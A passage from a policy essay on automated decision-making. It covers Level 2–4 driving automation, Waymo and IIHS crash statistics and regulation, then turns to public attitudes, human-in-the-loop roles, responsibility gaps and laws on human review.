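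Mercedes-Benz designed its Level 3 system, Drive Pilot, to stop the car if the driver did not respond to a takeover request within ten seconds. In the meantime, it kept braking or steering to avoid collisions. This removes much of the danger when the system recognises that it needs help. The design does not protect against obstacles that the sensors miss, because the system then issues no request. A car that stops in a motorway lane can also cause a crash.

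Both levels also raise the question of who should be held responsible for a crash. Mütze considers it unfair that a Level 2 driver remains responsible when the system does most of the driving and the driver has had no training in supervising it. Level 3 shifts responsibility towards the manufacturer, but less clearly than advertisements might suggest. According to Seymour, a German court would ask whether the system malfunctioned and whether the driver made a mistake, such as ignoring a request to take over. A data recorder helps by showing whether the driver or the system was in control at each moment.

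Critics of semi-autonomous cars disagree about what should replace them. Mütze would ban hands-free driving at Level 2, and lane changes that the system starts by itself, until researchers agree that they are safe. He wants manufacturers to develop Level 3 and above instead. In *Unsettled Issues Concerning Semi-Automated Vehicles*, Favaro (2020) draws the main line between Levels 3 and 4, as Google did. In *Hands on the Wheel*, a law-review article, Pearl (2018) expects driverless cars to be much safer than semi-autonomous ones but does not ask for a ban. She proposes government approval before sale, compulsory systems that warn inattentive drivers, honest product names and training for buyers. She also worries that crashes of semi-autonomous cars could turn the public against driverless ones.

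### What Waymo's crash record shows

Waymo has by far the largest public record at Level 4. By June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares their crashes, regardless of fault, with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts and approximate intervals below are calculated from the differences and percentages Waymo publishes, assuming that the human rate is known exactly.

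| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected with human drivers | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% (85–99%) |

The reduction was greatest at junctions, where Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes compared with an expected 404. Rear-end crashes were only about half as frequent as expected, at 88 compared with 169. Kusano and colleagues (2025), most of them Waymo employees, found the same pattern in a peer-reviewed paper covering the first 56.7 million miles. Injury crashes at junctions were 96% lower (interval 87% to 99%).

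The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, has produced an independent estimate. In *Rise of the machines*, a preprint, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) studied about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024. American companies had to report even trivial contact involving an automated car, while human drivers often report nothing. To make the records comparable, Teoh and colleagues read the description of each Level 4 crash, including those of Waymo's competitors, and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. Only 22% of the 736 crashes met that test.

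On that basis, Waymo's cars had 64 crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Their crash rate was 68% lower (ratio 0.32, 95% interval 0.25 to 0.40). Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often. They were also hit from behind 40% less often, though chance could explain that difference.

The crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, but that figure is based on two crashes.

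Comparisons of Waymo's cars with human drivers depend as much on the human crash rate used as on the count of Waymo's crashes. For San Francisco, Waymo assumes that human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, whereas Teoh and colleagues found 1.27. The figures for Phoenix are 1.95 and 1.33, and Waymo's correction for unreported crashes would produce a gap of about that size. Geography probably explains most of the gap that remains in San Francisco after that correction. Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, and crash rates are higher in dense districts, while Teoh and colleagues used the average for the whole urban area.

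Waymo's adjustment is reasonable, but the 90% reduction in injury crashes it reports for San Francisco depends heavily on that adjustment. Compared with the lower human rate, Waymo's 0.67 injury crashes per million miles would be a 47% reduction, even though its count includes injuries that nobody reported to the police. Waymo's cars therefore do seem to have a lower injury crash rate than human drivers, but the size of the difference is much less certain.

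Deaths are still too rare to compare Waymo's cars with human drivers. At the human rate in the IIHS data, 50 million miles would produce 1.1 fatal crashes on average. Waymo recorded none, but a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have a one-in-three chance of the same result.

### What the comparison leaves out

The human drivers in these comparisons include drunk, tired and distracted people, often in old cars. Critics cited in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) suggest that the results mostly show the value of automatic emergency braking. A study by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo gives some reason to doubt this. Over 25 million miles, bodily injury claims for Waymo's cars were 92% lower than for all human-driven cars and 90% lower than for recent human-driven models. But no comparison has shown how Waymo's cars would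 do against sober, attentive people in new cars.

Waymo's results exclude motorways, and none of its five areas has much snow. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS study's 64 crashes were empty, which left fewer people to injure, though empty cars may also add traffic. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), its president, David Harkey, describes the cars as safer "on a limited scale" and says the government needs better data to monitor a large expansion.

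Driverless cars still rely on people in some situations. When a Waymo car meets an unusual situation, it can send a request for information to a remote employee. Unlike at Level 3, nobody has to take the wheel within seconds, but the employees can become a bottleneck. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars sent so many requests for confirmation at dark traffic lights that staff fell behind, and some cars blocked the road. The crash figures therefore reflect the cars and their remote staff together.

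Teoh and colleagues' crash rates cover only Waymo, so a regulator cannot assume that every Level 4 system performs like Waymo's. Cruise, a former rival, did not publish enough mileage data for the researchers to calculate its crash rate. It ended driverless operations in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path.

### Level 2: investigations and insurance claims

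Much of what the public knows about Level 2 crashes comes from defect investigations. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, reviewed 956 Tesla crashes in an Autopilot inquiry closed in April 2024. In 211 of them, the front of the car hit a vehicle or obstacle when an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the collision or reduce its force. Investigators could tell how long the hazard had been visible in 109 crashes, and in 59 of those it had been visible for at least five seconds. They found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse seemed to have played a part.

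Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to strengthen the warnings to drivers, and NHTSA opened another inquiry into whether the recall had worked. In January 2025 the agency expanded an investigation of Ford's BlueCruise after two fatal crashes. In October 2025 it began examining reports that Tesla's more advanced Level 2 system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), had run red lights and broken other traffic rules.

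Like accident reports, these investigations cannot show how often supervision fails. Tesla reported one crash per 6.36 million miles with Autopilot on in the third quarter of 2025, compared with an American average of one per 702,000 miles. But drivers use Autopilot mainly on motorways, which have fewer crashes per mile than other roads. Tesla's cars are also newer than average, and Tesla counts only crashes that set off an airbag or similar restraint, while the national figure includes milder ones. Comparing Autopilot with Waymo would be no better, because Waymo's published record excludes motorways.

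Insurers can make a fairer comparison of similar cars with and without the system. In July 2024 IIHS and its affiliate, the Highway Loss Data Institute, published studies of Nissan and BMW models. The two groups found no convincing evidence that partial automation prevented crashes beyond those that emergency braking and other crash-avoidance features already prevented. Harkey concluded that partial automation was a convenience and not a safety technology.

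The studies covered fairly old systems, and insurers usually know only whether a car has the system, not whether it was on. If drivers used the system for 10% of their miles and it cut crashes by 20% while in use, total crashes would fall by only 2%, which claims data could easily miss. A 20% increase in crashes during use would be equally hard to detect. The evidence gives no good reason to expect a large benefit from Level 2, but it does not show that Level 2 makes driving more dangerous.

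### The case for keeping partly automated cars

Defenders argue that more people will die if we wait for perfect automation. Waymo cites modelling by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, in which releasing cars slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting for much safer ones. The argument supports a semi-autonomous car only if the car and its driver together are safer than the driver alone, which the insurers could not establish for Level 2. The evidence for emergency braking is much stronger. According to Waymo's summary of the research, it roughly halves the crashes in which a car runs into the one ahead. A ban on Level 2 could still allow emergency braking, because it intervenes only briefly and the driver does the rest.

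Partly automated cars are also available far beyond the areas that robotaxis serve. Someone who drives long distances between small towns, where Waymo doesn't operate, can still buy a Level 2 car. Its help with steering and speed may make the journey less tiring, but it does little for people who cannot drive, since Level 2 still requires a capable driver.

Manufacturers can use data from customers' cars to improve their systems. Waymo reached Level 4 without selling Level 2 cars, but it still relied on paid test drivers. Of the 736 Level 4 crashes in the IIHS study, 211 happened with only an in-car driver supervising. A ban on every human-machine pair on public roads would end testing with human drivers and so delay the driverless cars meant to replace those pairs. An exemption for testing would need its own safeguards, as the death in Tempe showed.

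Another argument for Level 3 is that a manufacturer has a financial reason to limit its system to conditions the car can handle if it is responsible for crashes while the system is on. Mercedes-Benz's first version worked only on mapped German motorways, at up to 60 kilometres an hour, and not in heavy rain, tunnels or roadworks. Those limits made the system safer but much less attractive to buyers.

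### What regulators allow

Vehicle rules in Europe and many other countries come from a United Nations forum in Geneva. According to S&P Global, UN Regulation 157 now allows Level 3 systems to drive at up to 130 kilometres an hour and change lanes. Each country must still adopt the rule into its own law. Few have, and S&P Global names only Croatia, the Czech Republic and Germany. Regulation 171, which covers Level 2, allows hands-free motorway driving and lane changes that the system starts itself, if the car monitors the driver. Mütze had asked regulators to ban such systems.

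Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 legally distinguishes self-driving cars from assisted ones. To be authorised as self-driving, a car must be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver. The person in the driver's seat then cannot be prosecuted for how the car drives while the system is on, but must respond to a takeover request. The Act therefore accepts Level 3. It also leaves Level 2 legal, but makes it an offence to market an assisted car as self-driving. The government plans to have the full scheme in force in the second half of 2027.

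China prohibits hands-free driving at both Level 2 and Level 3, according to S&P Global. Its industry ministry nevertheless approved two Level 3 models for limited use in December 2025, one at up to 50 kilometres an hour in Chongqing and the other at up to 80 in Beijing. Volkswagen followed with a Level 3 system on two Chinese models, according to Carscoops' *Volkswagen's Level 3 Debuts On Two Cars The West Will Never See* (2026).

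The United States does not require government approval before a company sells a Level 2 or Level 3 system. NHTSA relies on crash reports, investigations and recalls, and in June 2025 it raised the threshold for reporting minor crashes. States provide some of the missing oversight. Nevada allowed Drive Pilot, and California allowed it in parts of the state. California's vehicle regulator also pursued Tesla over the name "Autopilot", which an administrative judge found misleading in December 2025. Tesla later stopped using the name in the state. Pearl had asked for honest names seven years earlier, but her proposal for approval before sale has not become law.

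### The retreat from Level 3

Regulators have not had to ban Level 3 in Europe, because most manufacturers have given up selling it there.

| Manufacturer | Level 3 system | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Audi | Announced in 2017 | Abandoned in 2020 before customers could use it |
| Honda | Launched in Japan in 2021 | Leased on 100 cars |
| Mercedes-Benz | Launched in Germany in 2022 | Missing from the updated S-Class in 2026 |
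| BMW | Launched in Germany in 2024 | Withdrawn in mid-2026 |
| Stellantis | Planned | Shelved in 2025 |
| General Motors | Planned for 2028 | Still in development |

BMW's Level 3 system cost about €6,000 and let drivers look away from the road on approved motorways, but only in traffic moving at up to 60 km/h. Its Level 2 system works hands-free at up to 130 km/h, though the driver must keep watching the road. Joachim Post, BMW's head of development, says in BMWBlog's *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (2026) that too few customers would pay for Level 3. Safety requirements account for part of the price. The car must keep control even if a component fails, so it needs extra sensors and backup brakes, steering and power, as Auto.cz's *BMW udělalo krok zpět od autonomní jízdy levelu 3* explains.

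Mercedes-Benz gives similar reasons. Its technology chief, Jörg Burzer, now says the company introduced Level 3 too early. Hindustan Times' *Mercedes-Benz backs away from Level 3 autonomy, focuses on Level 2++ tech* reports that the company plans to skip the level and go on to Level 4. Auto.cz's *Drive Pilot předběhl dobu, připouští Mercedes-Benz* reports instead that the company is still developing a Level 3 system for speeds up to 130 kilometres an hour and expects Level 4 in its private cars only after 2030. BMW is also continuing its research. General Motors plans to put an eyes-off system in the 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ and later in cheaper models, according to Walford's *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ* (2026).

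These manufacturers have in a sense skipped Level 3, but by moving down to Level 2, whereas Google moved up to Level 4. Their choice fits the economic model in which firms stop at partial automation when further accuracy costs more than it saves. An unpaid supervising driver costs them less than backup brakes and legal responsibility. Mütze's argument that regulators need not extend Level 2 because Level 3 is already available has therefore weakened since 2024.

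### Would a ban on Level 2 reduce harm?

To apply the ban condition to Level 2, let *H* be the harm from manual driving with emergency braking, *P* the harm from Level 2 driving, *M* the harm from driverless cars, and *q* the share of Level 2 driving that moves to driverless cars.

Suppose that manual driving causes 100 units of harm over a given distance (*H*) and driverless cars cause 32, the ratio from the IIHS study. If Level 2 driving causes 95 (*P*), a ban reduces harm only if more than 7.4% of that driving moves to driverless cars rather than back to manual driving. If *P* is 100, any move to driverless cars is enough. If *P* is 105, the ban reduces harm even if everyone goes back to manual driving. The insurers' studies cannot distinguish between these values, so *P* is the most important unknown.

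*M* is also uncertain, because drivers use Level 2 mostly on motorways and the ratio of 32 comes from city streets. *q* would probably be very small for now, because most people who own a Level 2 car cannot buy a driverless one and Waymo serves only some cities. At *q* = 2% and *P* = 100, a ban would cut harm by about 1.4%, and every driver who uses the system would lose a convenience. The case for a complete ban therefore depends mainly on showing that Level 2 is worse than manual driving.

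To assess Mütze's narrower ban, a regulator would instead need to compare the crash rates of hands-free and hands-on Level 2 systems on the same roads, because most drivers who lost hands-free driving would keep a hands-on system. Manufacturers could supply these figures if regulators required them to report miles driven with each system switched on.

### Would a ban on Level 3 reduce harm?

The market has already shown where many Level 3 users would go. When BMW and Mercedes-Benz withdrew their systems, they offered customers better Level 2 systems instead. The ban condition therefore needs another term. If a share *r* moves to Level 2, a ban reduces harm only if

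*qM* + *rP*₂ + (1 − *q* − *r*)*H* < *P*₃

where *P*₂ and *P*₃ are the harms at Levels 2 and 3. If nobody can switch to a driverless car, and Level 2 is about as safe as manual driving, the ban helps only if Level 3 is more dangerous than both. A ban that moved drivers from a system built to stop safely by itself to one that needs constant supervision at twice the speed could easily make things worse.

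*P*₃ is almost entirely unknown because few people have used Level 3. At the human rate of 1.49 injury crashes per million miles in the IIHS data, researchers would need about 120 million miles for a good chance of detecting a 20% reduction. If 10,000 cars each covered 1,300 miles a year with the system on, that would take more than nine years, and longer on motorways, where crashes are rarer. Regulators could learn sooner from the cars' data recorders how often drivers fail to respond to a takeover request and whether the car then stops safely.

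## Surveys and moral arguments about decisions without a person

Surveys show that many people want a person to decide about them even if a machine would make fewer mistakes, but their answers depend heavily on the arrangement the question describes.

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, has asked about parole (2018), hiring and medicine (2022) and benefit fraud (2025). Busch and colleagues surveyed patients at 74 hospitals for *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* (2025). In late 2020, the polling company Ipsos asked about autonomous weapons. The table paraphrases the questions.

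| Subject | Respondents | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 11,004 US adults | Should AI make the final hiring decision? | 71% against, 7% in favour |
| Medicine | The same 11,004 | How would you feel if your own provider relied on AI to diagnose disease and recommend treatment? | 60% uncomfortable, 39% comfortable |
| Medicine | 13,806 patients in 43 countries | Should a physician or AI lead the decision? | 73% preferred a physician |
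| Parole | 4,594 US adults | Is it acceptable to use automated risk scores for people up for parole? | 56% no, 42% yes |
| War | Nearly 19,000 adults in 28 countries | Do you support weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention? | 61% opposed, 21% in favour |
| Benefit fraud | 5,023 US adults | How large a role should AI play in searching for fraud in benefit claims? | 70% said at least a small one |

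Only the questions about hiring and war clearly describe a machine acting alone. The others describe a human-machine pair or don't specify the person's role. The difference matters because 71% of Pew's respondents opposed AI making the final hiring decision, while only 41% opposed employers using it to review job applications.

Some of the resistance comes from doubts about accuracy, which better evidence could change. In Pew's 2022 survey, 40% expected AI to reduce the number of mistakes by health providers and 27% expected it to increase them. But most of the hospital patients wanted a physician in charge even if accuracy was slightly lower, though nobody told them how many missed diagnoses that would mean. Opinion on weapons also depends on the circumstances. In survey experiments published in 2016, Michael Horowitz found that Americans objected less to autonomous weapons when these would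 protect American troops better than the alternatives.

On legal decisions, Crootof and colleagues cite an experiment by Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman in which people saw a decision as less legitimate the more AI was involved. But they cared far more about whether the data had been collected for that decision or bought from a data broker than about who or what decided.

### What people do when they can adjust the output

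Survey respondents have no money at stake in their answers, but in *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) paid people for accurate predictions. Their 292 participants, mostly students in Zurich, used nine facts about each of a set of American pupils to predict how the pupils had ranked in a national mathematics test. For each block of five pupils, participants chose to receive estimates from either a statistical model or another person. They knew that both were wrong by 15 to 20 percentiles on average.

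Sele and Chugunova randomly assigned 108 participants to submit the estimates unchanged and let the other 184 adjust them. Participants chose the model 66% of the time when they could not make changes, and 7 percentage points more often when they could. Those who could make changes also felt more confident in their predictions, but their average error was larger, at 18.0 percentiles compared with 17.4.

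Participants changed 63% of the estimates, but they were no more likely to change the worst ones. They adjusted 60% of the estimates that were wrong by at least 26 percentiles, compared with 64% of the better estimates, and they adjusted the worse ones by a smaller amount. They had the same nine facts as the model and never learned the right answers, so they had little means of recognising a large error.

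The loss was small, and an organisation might accept it to get staff to use a better tool. In this experiment, greater use of the model could not offset the loss because the model and the other person were equally accurate. With the same changes in uptake and accuracy, letting people adjust would offset the loss only if the alternative were at least 8.6 percentiles less accurate than the model (0.6 divided by 0.07). That is a large gap, but experts with their own information might make better adjustments than these students did.

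Participants were asked how often a person should monitor algorithms that make important decisions, on a scale from 0 (never) to 100 (always), and their average answer was 75. Their own monitoring had just made the results worse, though nobody had told them so. They may want human monitoring even if it makes decisions somewhat less accurate, or they may mistakenly believe that it doesn't reduce accuracy.

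### What a preference can justify

When a decision mainly affects one person, that person's preference is a good reason to give them a choice. A patient who knows that software misses fewer tumours can still reasonably ask for a doctor. A housing agency could likewise divide its cases by letting each claimant choose between an official and software.

People's preferences also affect how much good a machine does. If a tenth of women stopped attending breast screening because no radiologist would look at their scans, a health service would have to weigh the cancers it no longer found against the benefits of the machine. Researchers can use a survey to anticipate such a drop, but they need attendance records to find out whether people do what they said they would.

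A majority's discomfort with a machine does not show that the machine is dangerous, and it gives the majority no obvious right to impose a less accurate method on everyone else. Most people who answer a survey question about parole will never apply for it. Someone who insists on driving a car themselves puts pedestrians at risk as well. Flint, Michigan, used a machine-learning tool to find water pipes that needed replacing, then dropped it in 2018 under pressure from residents. Human decision-makers found defective pipes at a far lower rate, according to *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020). The residents had good reason to distrust their officials, who had let lead into the water, but the change left some households drinking from lead pipes for longer.

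### Nine jobs for the person

Asking whether people want a human involved doesn't specify what the human would do. Crootof and colleagues distinguish nine roles and warn that one person often fills several at once. The table lists what each role would mean for an official who works with housing software, and a way to check it.

| Role | The official's job | What would show success |
|---|---|---|
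| Corrective | Fix errors, adapt rules to unusual cases, counter bias | Errors with and without the official |
| Resilience | Take over or stop the software when it fails | Performance during real or simulated faults |
| Justificatory | Explain the decision | Whether the explanation is true and the claimant can use it |
| Dignitary | Treat the claimant as a person | No agreed measure |
| Accountability | Answer for the result | Whether blame falls on those with control |
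| Stand-in | Show that somebody has done something about automation | Nothing beyond being there |
| Friction | Slow the process | Number of people harmed before a fault is stopped |
| "Warm body" | Keep a job | Number of jobs |
| Interface | Help the claimant use the system | Completed claims and correct entries |

Accuracy data can show whether an official corrects the software's errors, though correcting bias also requires agreement on what counts as bias. The data can test resilience only if they cover the software's failures, since an official who is useless on an ordinary day might still stop the next Robodebt. An agency can measure friction, interface work and jobs, but not with accuracy data. Dignity, justification and accountability depend partly on what a government owes the people it decides about. A finding that the official adds errors therefore shows how much accuracy the government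 would lose by keeping the official, but not whether these three reasons justify the loss.

The roles require different powers. An official who corrects errors must be able to change the result, while one who explains decisions only needs to understand them. Crootof and colleagues observe that someone whose job is to absorb blame may only need to be present, even without any power.

Advocates often defend keeping a person for one purpose by citing another. In 2023, supporters of a California bill to require human operators in self-driving trucks said it would both improve safety and protect the state's 60,000 truckers. Protecting jobs is a legitimate aim, but retraining or income support might achieve it without putting a supervisor in every cab. If the aim is safety, the decision should depend on crash data.

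### The case for keeping a person

The argument from being heard starts from cases like that of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman Huq discusses. She lost the chance of federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her, and the error came to light only because one official took the trouble to look into it. A claimant may know something that isn't in any database, and she may value telling her story to someone who can act on it, even if she loses.

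Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia tested part of this in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022). In their experiments, ordinary people judged proceedings before a human judge to be fairer than the same proceedings before an AI. Giving the parties a hearing and making the AI's decision easier to understand offset some of this difference. Much of what people miss may therefore be the hearing, which many human decisions also lack. Judges in Utah, for example, decided from a file, although the Dane County judge did hold a hearing.

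Mercy is harder to design into a system. An official who shows mercy applies the rule correctly and then declines to enforce it in full. Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that algorithms cannot yet handle and perhaps never will, and that automated decisions rely too heavily on what can be counted. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) proposes three considerations for judging whether a rule respects unusual people: how far it takes account of the individual, how uncertain its result is for that person, and how much harm a mistake would do. The right to be an exception need not always require a person, because software could pass decisions that are uncertain and could do harm to an official. But software often fails to detect unusual cases, and so does not pass them on.

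Solove and Matsumi themselves say that people often review algorithms badly, so their argument better supports having officials decide some cases from the beginning than having them approve a machine's output.

A third argument is that a government owes people reasons for using its power, and that somebody must answer for those reasons. A letter can state accurately that income exceeded the limit, but the recipient can't ask it why the agency counted a dead husband's wages. An official can answer that question and admit a mistake. However, people also invent reasons, and Crootof and colleagues note that an official who does not understand the software can only rationalise the decision afterwards.

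Human reviewers also limit how fast a state can act. If an officer had spent half an hour on each of Robodebt's 20,000 weekly letters, the government would have needed about 286 officers working 35 hours a week, and someone would have had to request the money to hire them. Slowness reduces the number of people a bad policy harms before a court stops it. It also delays benefits that people who qualify need for rent, so an agency might slow down demands for repayment but not benefit payments. A legal cap on the number of letters would have the same effect without requiring anyone to review them.

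### A right to a better machine

Huq considers these arguments and rejects a general right to a human decision. He proposes instead a right to a well-calibrated machine decision, which would include protection for privacy, equality and fair process. He would use machines only for decisions that are made in large numbers and have enough history to support good predictions. He thinks machines should not decide when there is nothing suitable to predict, as when no measure captures how well an employee works, or when the decision requires moral judgment.

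His main objection is that correcting one person's case can make the whole system less accurate. He points to American federal sentencing, where judges gained discretion in 2005 after the Supreme Court made the sentencing guidelines advisory. Sentences then varied more from judge to judge, and some studies found that racial disparities also grew. This suggests that mercy may not go to those who deserve it most. But the variation doesn't necessarily mean the sentences were wrong. If the old guidelines were too harsh, some of the new inequality came from judges who were right to depart from them.

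Whether appeals help depends on who appeals and how well officials judge the appeals. They seem safer than a review of every decision, because only people with a complaint use them, but Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* imagines an appeal against school grades that mostly wealthy parents use, winning higher marks that their children did not earn. In the earlier housing example, the software alone refuses 460 of 1,000 claims, 80 of them wrongly, and wrongly pays another 20. Suppose half of the 80 people wrongly refused appeal, and a quarter of the 380 rightly refused. Officials then receive 40 good appeals and 95 bad ones. If they grant 80% of the good appeals and 20% of the bad ones, they correct 32 errors and add 19, so the total falls from 100 to 87. If they instead grant 40% of the bad ones, they add 38 errors and the total rises to 106. The appeals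 would still reduce harm if a wrongful refusal is more than about 1.2 times as bad as a wrongful payment.

A right to challenge the method itself, as Huq proposes, and not just a single debt, might have stopped Robodebt in 2017. But Catherine Taylor needed a home more than she needed a better background check for later applicants. A claimant could have both rights if the agency used what it learned from appeals to correct the system. The selective-labels problem also makes Huq's right hard to enforce, since a court could often check the machine's calibration only for the people the machine accepted.

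### A duty to automate

Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, goes further and argues that people should sometimes have a right to an automated decision, that organisations should have a duty to provide it, and that the law should sometimes forbid human intervention. She says lawmakers hold machines to an absolute standard and ignore the harm people already do. She wants them to compare people and machines on six points: performance, reach, explainability, ease of tracing failures, prospects for improvement, and liability.

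This matters morally because of the people whom human decisions harm. Suppose a health service keeps radiologists in charge because patients find that reassuring, and the radiologists dismiss 200 cancers a year that the software had correctly flagged. Those 200 patients had an interest in staying alive as well as in being treated with respect. Most will never learn that the software was right, so they seldom appear in the debate, whereas a machine's misdiagnosis is more likely to become widely known. An official who keeps a less accurate method for the sake of dignity should also justify that choice to the patients it harms.

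Lobel makes the right comparison, but her evidence often concerns something else. She cites a study in which algorithmic tools helped child-welfare caseworkers, which supports human-machine pairs. As an example of humans out of the loop, she describes aviation rules that let aircraft fly only 1,000 feet apart vertically if they use autopilot. But pilots remain on board to supervise and take over, the arrangement that failed on Air France 447. Her figure that human error causes 94% of serious road crashes comes from an American government study that identified the last failure in the chain of events before each crash. It does not show how many crashes a machine would prevent, or how many new ones it would cause.

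A duty to automate would also have to account for people who fare worse with the machine. A system can make fewer errors overall but more among disabled claimants, who would then lose an official who understood their circumstances. Existing law does not impose such a duty. Oxford Law Blogs' *From Optional to Obligatory* (2024) argues that English negligence law does not require a professional to use an AI device and follow it just because it is statistically superior. This does not refute Lobel, who wants the law to change, but it suggests that a legislature would at least have to define the task, the population and the harms, and require a test of the machine alone against the people it would replace.

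### The responsibility gap and the moral crumple zone

When a machine decides alone and someone suffers, it may be unclear whom to blame. Andreas Matthias (2004) called this the responsibility gap. He reasoned that we hold people responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they can foresee and control it. A machine that learns after it leaves the factory may act in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could predict. Society must then either give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of what they do.

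Robert Sparrow applied the argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He wrote that a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for each death. If a weapon truly chooses its own targets, its programmers did not make the choice, its commander could not control it, and the weapon cannot be punished. He concluded that armies should not use such weapons.

The gap is narrower than it first appears. Whoever decided to use the machine knew that it was unpredictable, and can answer for that decision even without foreseeing a particular error. Compensation does not require blame, as when the maker of the diabetic eye test accepts liability for its diagnoses. Many public systems do not learn by themselves, so their effects are easier to foresee. The people who designed Robodebt could foresee exactly what averaging would do. A gap may remain if everyone took reasonable care and a victim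 still wants someone to condemn, but that can also happen after an accident that involves no machine.

Adding a person to close the gap gives investigators someone to name, but it can misplace the blame. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the nearest human operator can take the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had little control, which protects the technology and the company behind it. The title compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a collision to protect the driver.

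Her main historical case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Operators shut off emergency cooling pumps because they thought the reactor had too much water, and newspapers attributed the accident to human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the relevant water level, a valve had jammed open without the operators knowing, and managers had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe. The operators did make the accident worse, but they were acting on misleading information in a room that others had designed.

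The Uber crash in Tempe is a more mixed example. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, but the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She deserved some of the blame for looking at her phone, but Uber had switched off the car's built-in emergency braking.

Elish chose well-known accidents to explain an idea, so they cannot show how often the person in the loop is blamed. Crootof and colleagues cite further evidence that American judges regularly hold that person liable for robot accidents instead of those who designed or deployed the machine. Having a person to punish does not make a human-machine pair more accountable than a machine alone, and it may make the pair less accountable if punishing the operator ends the search for whoever could have prevented the harm.

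Accountability requires different things when an official decides alone and when a machine does. The official must record reasons, and a superior or court must be able to overturn the decision. For a machine, an organisation must accept liability before the system starts, keep records that let others reconstruct each decision, and name someone who can stop the system and someone who can reverse a refusal. With no operator to blame, investigators at least have to look at the people who chose and built the system.

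A pair needs all of this, plus a record of who controlled what. Otherwise the supplier can say its software only advised, and the agency can say the official decided. The record should include what the software recommended, what evidence the official could see, how long the official had, and what would have happened after an override. A court needs these details to tell whether an official ignored an obvious error or never had a chance to find it.

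### What a nominal reviewer provides

Many of the people whom lawmakers count on to protect claimants may review decisions in name only. In Catalonia, staff use the RisCanvi software to assess prisoners' risk of reoffending. According to *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, they agree with it 96.8% of the time, although only 18% of its predictions of reoffending come true. They may still be using their own judgment, since the software may be right about most low-risk prisoners. But they see its assessment before pressing a button to confirm or change it, so the agency has no record of what they would have concluded alone.

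The clearest case is an official who has two minutes for each refusal and approves every one. The official corrects no errors and shows no mercy, so the pair is exactly as accurate as the software, and slower. A claimant who sends a letter about her broken leg or her lost payslips has not been heard if nobody with the power to respond reads it. The official can sign a statement of reasons but cannot defend it. Whether a signature alone respects the claimant's dignity is a moral judgment, but it is hard to see how pretending that someone considered her case could do so.

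The official does keep a job and slow the process a little, but an agency could slow it more cheaply with a waiting period. The official may also take the blame when a refusal proves unlawful, which helps the agency but not the claimant. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, warns that a rule requiring oversight can also make a faulty algorithm seem legitimate. A legislator who would have rejected the software on its own may accept it because an official will check every decision. In that case the nominal reviewer does more harm than having no reviewer, even without changing any decision, because the software would not otherwise have been used.

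## What laws and treaties require, allow and forbid

Many laws affect whether a person takes part in an automated decision, though few specify what that person must achieve. Crootof and colleagues divide these laws into those that require, encourage, discourage or prohibit a person in the loop.

### Four ways the law affects the person in the loop

Colorado passed a typical human-review requirement in 2022. When a government agency there uses facial recognition to make a decision with legal effects, a trained person with authority to change the decision must review it. Older laws can also require a person by accident. For example, usually only certain professionals may write prescriptions, so a person must still prescribe any drug that software recommends unless the state makes an exception, as Utah did.

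The law also encourages human-machine pairs in less visible ways. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, American developers can usually avoid review by the Food and Drug Administration if their software advises a health professional who can examine the basis for its recommendations. A team at Duke University worked closely with regulators to ensure that its warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, qualified. The exemption depends on how the developer intends professionals to use the software, even if they use it differently. Lawsuits give employers another reason to involve a person. Teachers in Houston successfully challenged a secret algorithm that their employer used to evaluate them, because they had no way to check its conclusions. Adding a person makes such decisions harder to challenge, even if that person never changes them.

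The law can also discourage human involvement. YouTube reportedly automates the removal of copyrighted videos partly because a human reviewer would have to consider fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without permission. More often the law neither requires nor discourages human involvement. No rule requires a person to approve each share trade, so firms that trade in millionths of a second do so without human approval.

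Crootof and colleagues found no outright ban on human involvement, but they describe two forerunners. Mandatory sentencing laws stopped judges from adjusting punishments to the individual, until later court decisions restored much of their discretion. Workers' compensation tables fix the payment for each injury. People still apply both, so the rules limit discretion without removing the person.

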